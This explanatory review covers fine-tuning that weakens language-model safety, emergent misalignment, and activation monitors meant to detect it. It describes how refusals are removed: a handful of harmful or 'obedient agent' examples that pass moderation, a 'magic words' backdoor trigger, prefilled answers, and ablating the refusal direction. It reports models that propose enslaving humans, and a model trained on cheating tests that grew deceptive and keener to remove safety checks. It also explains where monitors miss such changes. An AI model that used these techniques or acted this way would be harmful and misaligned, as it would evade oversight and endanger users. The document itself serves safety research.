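# Monitoring fine-tuning runs for harmful drift and restoring safety afterwards

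## Fine-tuning, the safety it can undo, and how the loss is measured

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Companies use it to give a general model a house style, a specialised skill or better knowledge of a narrow field. It can also make the model less safe, meaning less likely to decline harmful requests or to behave decently when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Sometimes training data that a careful reader would judge harmless causes this damage, and the person who ran the training may not notice. Monitoring means looking for such damage during or after a fine-tuning run, and repair means changing the finished model so that it behaves safely again.

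### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a large stack of numerical matrices, and the numbers in them are its weights. The model passes text through these matrices to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts these weights slightly.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. An early study of the safety problem, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, writes the procedure as a search for the weight update Δθ that minimises

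− Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ denotes the starting weights. For each example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions that the model sees before the conversation), uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. Training adjusts the weights to make the desired answers as probable as possible. The sum runs only over the trainer's own examples, so no term rewards the model for keeping a behaviour that they leave out. A dataset of customer emails, for example, is unlikely to include refusals to help build a bomb.

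Each training step uses a small batch of examples to adjust the weights slightly, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's service saves a checkpoint at the end of every epoch and keeps the last three. Each is a working model that the customer can prompt.

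Many trainers avoid changing all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it. The model then computes with W + s·BA, where s is a fixed scaling number and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, and together they hold 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as W. This makes training cheaper but not safe, since a small update can still change behaviour a great deal.

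In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer.

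### How a model learns to refuse

Developers use these techniques to teach refusals. They train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals as the desired answers. They also collect human judgements of which answers are better and use reinforcement learning to push the model towards those answers.

Developers add refusal to a model through training, and they can also build a model without it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had filtered safety-relevant queries and refusals out of this version's later training data, then rewarded it for answering every query. Researchers have traced much of refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. Refusal depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of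 chemistry, so training that changes those weights for another purpose can change refusal too.

### Ten examples for under twenty cents

In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API. Customers uploaded data, and OpenAI ran the training on its own machines without releasing the weights. Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would still refuse harmful requests after being fine-tuned this way.

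Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on ten harmful instructions from a public dataset, each paired with a harmful answer. The job cost less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 different harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmfulness rate, which is the share of responses rated 5, rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. The ten examples did not cover most of the instructions the model now answered.

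The team did the same to Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model whose weights Meta had published, where the ten examples amounted to five training steps. *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's guide to its own fine-tuning service, still tells customers that ten examples, the minimum it accepts, "isn't enough to noticeably influence model responses". That may be true for a customer's task, but in these experiments ten examples were enough to greatly weaken refusals.

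Two further experiments matter more for anyone who hopes to prevent the problem by screening data. In the first, the researchers wrote ten examples with no toxic content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and cheerfully carries out innocent requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. The second experiment involved no attack. The researchers trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

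| Training data | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers also used in testing.)

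The damage from ordinary data is smaller and depends on the training settings. Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended settings for Llama. Higher learning rates (larger updates per step) and smaller batches generally weakened safety further, but more epochs did not necessarily do so. Safety was consistently weaker for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with keeping it harmless, but they don't choose between these explanations.

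This loss is safety drift, an unintended change, caused by fine-tuning, in how a model handles harmful requests. The attack with ten harmful examples is deliberate, so it doesn't count as drift, but it shows how severe the same weakness can be. Henderson, Qi and colleagues' (2024) policy brief on the work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, concluded that fine-tuning adds no new bad behaviours and only removes the guardrails on existing ones, an account that looked incomplete a year later.

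### Misbehaviour far from the training task

In February 2025 Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported a different kind of damage. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained no violence or opinions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the tuned model rated its own alignment, meaning how well its goals and conduct match human values, at 40 out of 100. It refused to give a recipe for napalm, but when the researchers asked innocuous questions, such as what to do when bored or what it thought of humans and AI, it recommended taking expired medication and proposed that AIs enslave people.

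The team gave the name "emergent misalignment" to broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reported that training on only 500 distinct examples produced little misalignment.

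Three comparison models narrow down the cause. Betley's co-author Owain Evans, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work, describes them:

- A model that trained on the same kind of request with secure code showed no misalignment. Fine-tuning on code is therefore harmless in itself.
- A model whose training prompts asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching, showed essentially none. The flawed code alone did not seem to be enough; what differed was the intent it implied.
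- A jailbroken model, which had trained on complying with harmful requests, behaved quite unlike the insecure-code model. It gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often, while the insecure-code model still mostly refused harmful requests.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) corrected the finding from the teaching comparison in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset and again found it well behaved on the usual questions, but substantial misalignment appeared when they added cues from the training prompts, such as a remark that the task was for educational purposes. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning emergent misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. The stated reason had therefore confined the misalignment to such prompts without removing it, and the original test could not distinguish confinement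 from removal.

The result of the jailbroken comparison has held up, and Wang and colleagues provide independent support for treating weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as separate kinds of damage. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, more than insecure code did. They repeated the experiment on the helpful-only GPT-4o, which had no trained refusals to lose. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary model, so emergent misalignment cannot be just a severe case of weakened refusals. The group also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. In that setting safety training helped somewhat, since the helpful-only version became more misaligned.

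Checking a fine-tuned model therefore requires two kinds of test, because each may miss a problem that the other will detect. Harmful requests will detect safety drift, such as a willingness to explain how to make napalm, and open questions about boredom and wishes will detect a model like Betley's.

### The measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. If it declines 285 of 300, the rate is 95%. The refusal rate is roughly 100% minus Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate, but not exactly, because a response can be too vague or garbled to earn the top harm score without being a refusal.

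A model can achieve a high refusal rate by refusing everything, so testers also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to kill a stalled computer process. Reports on any repair that raises the refusal rate should also include the over-refusal rate.

A refusal rate also describes only the prompts in the test. Qi and colleagues showed this with a model they had trained to refuse harmful requests unless three "magic words" followed them. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests, which most auditors would accept, and 63.3% with the magic words.

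For emergent misalignment the usual measure is the misalignment rate: the share of coherent answers to open questions that a judge scores as misaligned. The judge is another language model, which gives each answer one score from 0 to 100 for alignment and another for coherence. The convention from Betley's paper, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, set it out, counts an answer as coherent above 50 and as misaligned below 30:

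misalignment rate = (coherent answers with alignment below 30) / (all coherent answers)

The standard test has eight questions, and Dubiński and colleagues sample 100 answers to each because the same model's answers vary. If the judge rates 50 of the 800 answers incoherent and scores 150 of the rest below 30, the misalignment rate is 150/750, or 20%. The rate excludes incoherent answers because fine-tuning can also make a model ramble, which is not evidence of malice.

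Published misalignment rates are hard to compare. Domingues and colleagues point out that they vary with the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, on top of the ordinary noise in safety tests. The rate also depends on whether refusals are counted. If 40 of 100 coherent answers are refusals and 15 are misaligned, the rate is 15% with refusals in the denominator and 25% without them. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter grader that did not count a mere wish for power as misalignment, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Betley's. A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour it includes. Domingues and colleagues scored fine-tuned models on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate had quite different profiles.

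A monitor is a procedure that scores a training run or checkpoint and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Its false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints it flags.

Suppose a fine-tuning run has 20 checkpoints. A full safety test afterwards shows that checkpoints 1 to 16 are safe and 17 to 20 are dangerous, say because their refusal rate has dropped below 90%. The monitor had raised an alarm at checkpoints 6, 11, 18, 19 and 20.

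- It missed one of four dangerous checkpoints, number 17: a false negative rate of 1/4, or 25%.
- It flagged two of 16 safe ones, numbers 6 and 11: a false positive rate of 2/16, or 12.5%.

The monitor classified 17 of the 20 checkpoints correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would have classified 16 correctly. Two of the monitor's five alarms were false, even with a false positive rate of only 12.5%, because safe checkpoints were much more common than dangerous ones. Raising the threshold trades fewer false positives for more false negatives. If a higher threshold removed the alarms at checkpoints 6, 11 and 18, the false positive rate would fall to zero and the false negative rate would double to 50%. Both rates also depend on the 90% cutoff used to define "dangerous".

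### Who can act, and with what access

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can see the most. It has the customer's data, the weights before and after training, and every step between, so it can use any monitor or repair. It can also refuse to release the result, and Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a service that does this. The service screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful output exceeds a threshold that customers cannot change. The data screen would probably let Betley's examples through, because insecure code doesn't obviously belong to any of those four categories. OpenAI is meanwhile leaving this business. It closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026,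 and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027.

The service's customers know the training data but have no access to the weights. Microsoft shows them the loss (how badly the model predicts the desired answers) and the share of tokens it predicts correctly, on both the training data and a held-back portion. These figures measure only success at the customer's task, so they can look good even while the run is removing the model's refusals. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended telling customers explicitly that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning.

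A developer who holds the weights, typically by downloading an open model such as Llama, can do almost everything a fine-tuning service can: read activations during training, save checkpoints as often as storage allows, compare the result with the original and edit it. However, nobody else has to approve the release, so these checks happen only if the developer chooses to run them. The developer may also have to find refusal examples elsewhere, because Henderson and colleagues found that most companies keep their safety mechanisms private even when they publish the model.

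A user who receives only a finished model can still prompt it and read its answers, and can therefore run the refusal and misalignment tests, filter the output, or reject the model. But the user usually lacks the training data, and so has no hint of which prompts to try. Dubiński and colleagues exposed hidden misalignment in models whose training data included insecure code by asking for every answer as a Python string. A user who did not know about the code would have little reason to ask for that format.

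## What changes inside a model when fine-tuning weakens its safety

Catching this damage early, or undoing it without repeating the safety training, requires some idea of where refusal sits in a model and what fine-tuning does to it. Most of the leading ideas date from 2024 and come from experiments on open chat models. The evidence includes correlations, interventions in which researchers alter the model or its training and see how its behaviour changes, and theoretical arguments. Nearly all of it concerns refusals. For emergent misalignment, the main candidates for what changes inside the model are directions tied to its persona, which some monitors track.

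### The refusal direction

At each layer a model represents each token as a vector of numbers, its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They recorded activations at the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, just before the answer begins. At each layer and token position they computed

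r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

and kept the r that worked best on held-out prompts.

So far this is only a correlation, since harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in many ways. The team then intervened. To remove the direction, they took every activation x, at every layer and token, and subtracted its component along r̂, which is r scaled to length one:

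x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

If r̂ lay along the first axis, removing the direction would change the activation (3, 4) to (0, 4). The direction was added using x′ = x + r at the layer r came from. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing when the direction was removed. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous.

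The same removal can be made permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the activations, using W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW. The edit costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-weight model and barely affects most other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad knowledge test before the edit and 79.8% after.

This is strong evidence about a fixed model, but the experiments involved no fine-tuning. They show that losing the direction would be enough to disable refusal, not that training on customer emails makes a model lose it. Arditi and colleagues also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger".

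Later work found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with safety refusals grouping apart from those caused by a missing capability or an unclear request. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Steering along one direction can therefore control refusal, but a monitor that tracks only one could miss a loss of refusal that involves another.

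### The first few tokens

A second account concerns the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they forced each answer to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed by changing little more than the opening words.

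To check whether it had, the researchers fed harmful answers to the safety-trained model and the base model and compared their predictions at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵥ p_safe(v) · log [p_safe(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and D is zero where the two models make identical predictions. D was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the answer. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

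Fine-tuning also mostly changes how the model begins its answers. The team trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples and tested it every two steps. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. This is partly because a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening such as "Sure" a tiny probability p, so the training loss, −log p, is large and produces a large change to the weights.

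These measurements are correlational, but an intervention supports them. Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual correction at each token t by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ · [log p_original − log p_tuned])

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the two probabilities are the ones the original and tuned models give the desired token. They are equal at the start, so wₜ = 1 and training proceeds normally. As the tuned model's probability rises above the original's, wₜ shrinks, faster where βₜ is large. The team set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that.

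With this restraint, training on the 100 harmful examples led to harmful answers to 4.6% of requests instead of 88.9%. After training on SAMSum, a harmless set of chat conversations with summaries, the rate was 3.2% with the restraint and 23.4% without it. The restraint lowered the summarising score only from 51.7 to 50.1, but it reduced accuracy on school mathematics more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. In Llama-2, at least, protecting five tokens prevents most of the damage. Gemma 1.1 7B hardly drifted on harmless data even without the restraint, so for that model only the tests with harmful data are informative.

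Two later papers refine this account. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on safety preferences in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, the paper's measure of how strongly the model suppresses the text averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard training. Shallowness therefore seems to come from the usual training method, not from a limit of the models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. Activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text better as the response got longer. A model's output may be only shallowly safe even when its activations still clearly indicate harm, which fits Zhao's separation of harmfulness from refusal.

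### A small share of the weights

If refusal depends on a few weights, a developer could freeze them during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for such weights in two Llama-2 chat models. They estimated how much the loss L would change if they set a given weight to zero:

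importance of Wᵢⱼ = average of |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ|

They scored each weight once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored high only on the first. Deleting these weights, fewer than 3% of the model's 7 billion, eliminated almost all of its refusals, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. They also split each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and found that removing fewer than 100 of 4,096, about 2.5%, had a similar effect.

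The result depends on not deleting the weights that ordinary tasks need. When the researchers deleted the weights most important for refusal without excluding those, accuracy fell to about 35%.

Deletion shows that the selected weights are necessary for refusal, but freezing them during fine-tuning did not preserve it. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples with no weights frozen, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. The figure was still 94% when Wei and colleagues froze 48% of all weights, starting with the most safety-critical, and 89% when they froze 67%. Freezing helped substantially only when the training set had ten examples. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights, though they did not trace any.

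### Can safety be separated from everything else?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety occupies its own set of directions in the weights, as many repairs assume. For each of five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, they took the difference between the weights of the safety-trained model and its base version, and ranked the directions in that difference by how much of the change each accounts for. If the columns of U are the top directions, then P = UUᵀ projects any later weight update Δ onto them. PΔ is the part of the update inside the supposed safety subspace, and (I − P)Δ is the part outside it.

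Updates from harmful training and from mathematics training fell inside the subspace to the same degree. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful update should fall inside it more. Keeping only PΔ also strengthened both kinds of learning, compared with keeping the same number of random directions, though the boost to harm looks larger than the boost to mathematics in Llama-2 7B. With half the directions kept, that model scored 26% on mathematics, against 25% for a random half, and 2.61 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, against 2.09.

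Next, in an experiment that resembled a repair, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. This reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random directions did, and it reduced mathematics accuracy faster. They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. In the standard chat models, harmful updates overlapped most with mathematics updates, not with the safety training that they undo. In the activations, too, two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics problems.

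These findings can be reconciled with the refusal direction and Wei's 3%, because the experiments tested different claims. Arditi and Wei showed that a small edit can disable refusal in one fixed model. Ponkshe and colleagues accept this but dispute the stronger claim that the same directions affect only safety and continue to do so as the model changes. Wei's failed freezing experiment supports their position. However, they tested only linear subspaces and, unlike Wei, did not first subtract the directions that ordinary tasks need. Selecting directions more carefully might better separate safety from other abilities.

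Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, add a theoretical argument against protecting only one part of the model. A layer with weights W and incoming activation h produces f(Wh). If fine-tuning changes them by ΔW and Δh, the output changes by approximately

f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Restricting ΔW leaves the first term free. Holding Δh near zero on a set of test prompts leaves the second free to do harm on other prompts. The first half of the argument needs a qualification: for a given prompt, h can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. A tight limit on every layer would therefore restrain both terms, and the argument applies mainly to methods that protect selected layers or directions.

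Repairs that edit only a "safety" part of the model, including methods that project or merge weights, will probably remove some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. That loss may be acceptable, but the only way to find out is to test the model on the customer's task as well as measure its refusal rate. Restoring the weights that Wei's method selects might also leave any new routes around them in place.

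### The safety basin

A different picture is concerned with how far the weights have moved. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, a separate group at Georgia Tech and IBM, added random changes to the weights θ of four chat models and measured

f(α) = S(θ + α·d̂)

S is the share of 80 harmful requests that the model does not refuse. The random direction d̂ is as large as the weights in each layer, so α = 0.5 means a change half as large as the weights. Near α = 0, in a region Peng and colleagues call the safety basin, the models stayed as safe as before. Beyond some distance from the original weights, safety collapsed almost all at once, whereas general ability declined gradually from the start.

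"Navigating the Safety Landscape" proposes that harmful fine-tuning drags a model out of its "safety basin", the region of nearby weights where it stays safe. The paper plots checkpoints of Llama-2-7B-Chat saved after each of five epochs of training on 100 harmful examples, and they move out of the basin. When 100 safe examples were added to the training data, the model stayed in the basin and kept refusing harmful requests.

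The random changes are a real intervention, but they show little about how far a fine-tuning run can safely go because, as the researchers acknowledge, a random direction is almost at right angles to the path that training takes. The plotted path describes the change without testing its cause, since a model that ends up answering harmful requests is outside the basin by definition. The team also proposed using the basin's average depth to predict risk before fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna, another open chat model, scored 73. After training on ten harmful examples, they failed to refuse 85.2% and 89.2% of requests respectively, but a four-point difference between two models is weak evidence that depth predicts risk.

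Later work has made the idea more precise. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin formally and uses it in a training method that tries to keep the weights inside it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a lower limit on safety after fine-tuning. The limit drops as the weights move further from their starting point and is higher when the basin is larger. This guarantee is theoretical and applies to average safety under small random changes to the tuned weights, not to the exact model deployed.

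Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about ordinary fine-tuning in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and subtracted the starting weights to get a "danger direction". A "safety direction" came from a copy trained on safety preferences. In an intervention, they moved the weights along the danger direction, and safety steadily fell. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured how far the weights had moved along each direction.

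Movement along the danger direction rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. That movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. This evidence is correlational, though a basin with a steep edge would produce the same delayed collapse. Because of the delay, a behavioural test early in a run could give reassuring results after much of the dangerous movement has happened.

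### Why some harmless data does more damage

Some harmless datasets weaken a model's safety more than others. In 2024 He and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose activations most resembled those of known harmful examples. Most were requests for lists. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) tested whether this resemblance to harmful text explained the loss of safety. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by activation and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of list requests. The model then gave harmful answers to 56.3% of test requests, compared with 40.7% after training on He's selection. The rate was 68.7% after training on a cluster from Dolly, close to the 75.0% after training on 100 deliberately harmful examples. They argue that when training examples closely resemble one another, the model fits them too narrowly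 and loses its earlier safety training.

Their main experiment varied the safety training. Meta has not published the data it used to train Llama-2 to refuse, so the team trained its own chat models from the Llama-2 base versions, using 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 safety examples. For each later fine-tuning dataset, they trained versions with the 5,000 safety examples most similar to that dataset, the 5,000 least similar, or 5,000 chosen at random. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between activations at the final token. The table gives the share of harmful answers after the later fine-tuning.

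| Model and later training data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 7B, 100 harmful examples | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| 13B, 100 harmful examples | 80.7% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 73.3% |

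Safety usually held up worse when the safety data was similar to the later fine-tuning data, by as much as 10.33 points for the larger model on SAMSum. The experiment was an intervention, since it changed the safety data and retrained the models, but the proposed explanation, overfitting inside the model, remains a hypothesis. The effect reversed for the smaller model on harmful examples. The larger model trained on similar safety data was also less safe before the later fine-tuning, averaging 16.7% harmful answers against 10.3% for the one trained on dissimilar data, which may account for part of the gap. In every row of the results, using the full safety set instead of 5,000 random examples helped more than using the least similar examples instead of the most similar.

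Hsiung and colleagues recommend that fine-tuning services compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train several models and choose the model with the least overlap. A developer who has only downloaded a model usually lacks its safety data. Wang and colleagues score training examples without it. They compute the weight update that a single example would cause, then subtract the update's projection on the safety direction from its projection on the danger direction. Public datasets are enough to build both directions, so a developer with the weights can rank training examples by risk before the run begins.

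## Monitors that read a model's activations during training

Running a full behavioural test on every checkpoint takes a lot of work, because the model has to write dozens of answers and a judge has to score each one. Collecting activations takes less, because a model produces them as it reads a prompt, before it writes anything. Activations might also reveal damage that the test questions miss. Since 2025, three groups have built monitors that read activations, mainly to detect emergent misalignment. All of these monitors require access to the model's weights.

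### The "toxic persona" feature

A language model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break activations into more readable parts. It approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of directions from a very long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and zᵢ is its strength for the current token. The network can use only a few non-zero strengths at a time, which leads many of its components, called latents, to correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It uses 64 latents per token.

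To find the latents involved in emergent misalignment, they compared models before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran 44 open questions through the original GPT-4o and through nine versions fine-tuned on insecure code or plainly wrong advice, and computed how much each latent's average strength had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 latents that had risen most.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether it suppressed them.

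The latent with the strongest effect had the tenth-largest rise, so the group calls it latent 10. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and, in chats, on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play someone without scruples. When the researchers increased its activation, GPT-4o answered like a cartoon villain, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it and who behaves badly in other ways too.

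The rise in latent 10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the group's synthetic advice and code datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group had picked the latent for rising in many of the same models. They also didn't fix an alarm threshold and test it on new runs, so the detector's false negative and false positive rates are unknown.

Two other results are more informative, because latent 10 rose while answers to the standard questions showed no misalignment. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. When only 5% were bad, the latent rose substantially for both code and health advice, though the misalignment rate was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share reached 25% for bad health advice or 75% for insecure code.

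In the other, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks, such as hard-coding the answers that a test expects. This model also scored 0% on the 44 questions. But further tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks, and latent 10 was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions.

Based on these results, the group proposed using such features as an early-warning system. However, each data point in the mixture experiment is a separate finished model. The experiment therefore shows that the latent responds to a smaller amount of bad data than the questions do, but not that it would rise sooner within a single run.

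When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, the model sometimes became slightly incoherent and gave some misaligned replies, but latent 10 was barely active. They think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. Turning up latent 10 in the original model produced more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, which other latents control. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that some latents become less active in misaligned models, and that turning several of these back up can realign the models. A monitor that looks only for rising latents would miss these decreases.

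This analysis started from a known problem and a set of questions that exposed it. To partly test what an auditor could do without either, the group ranked latents by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning examples alone. Latent 10 ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100, so an auditor who read through the top 100 would probably notice something wrong. It is unclear whether this would hold after a long and varied training run, where many harmless things change too.

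### Persona vectors

Training a sparse autoencoder on this scale took 136 billion tokens of text. A persona vector is much cheaper. It is a single direction for a trait that the researcher names in advance, such as "evil", sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (to state invented facts). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, rebuilt the "evil" vector for four open models as follows. They had each model write 1,000 pairs of answers, one evil and one helpful, and discarded pairs that were incoherent or failed to show the trait. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers:

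v = (mean activation on evil answers) − (mean activation on helpful answers)

To monitor a run, they fed the same 20 prompts to each checkpoint and measured how far its mean activation h̄ₖ had moved along the vector since the start:

shift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. A positive shift means that the model has moved towards the trait. In their tests this shift was a fairly good guide to emergent misalignment. Given a random dangerous checkpoint and a random safe one, it ranked the dangerous one higher about 94% of the time.

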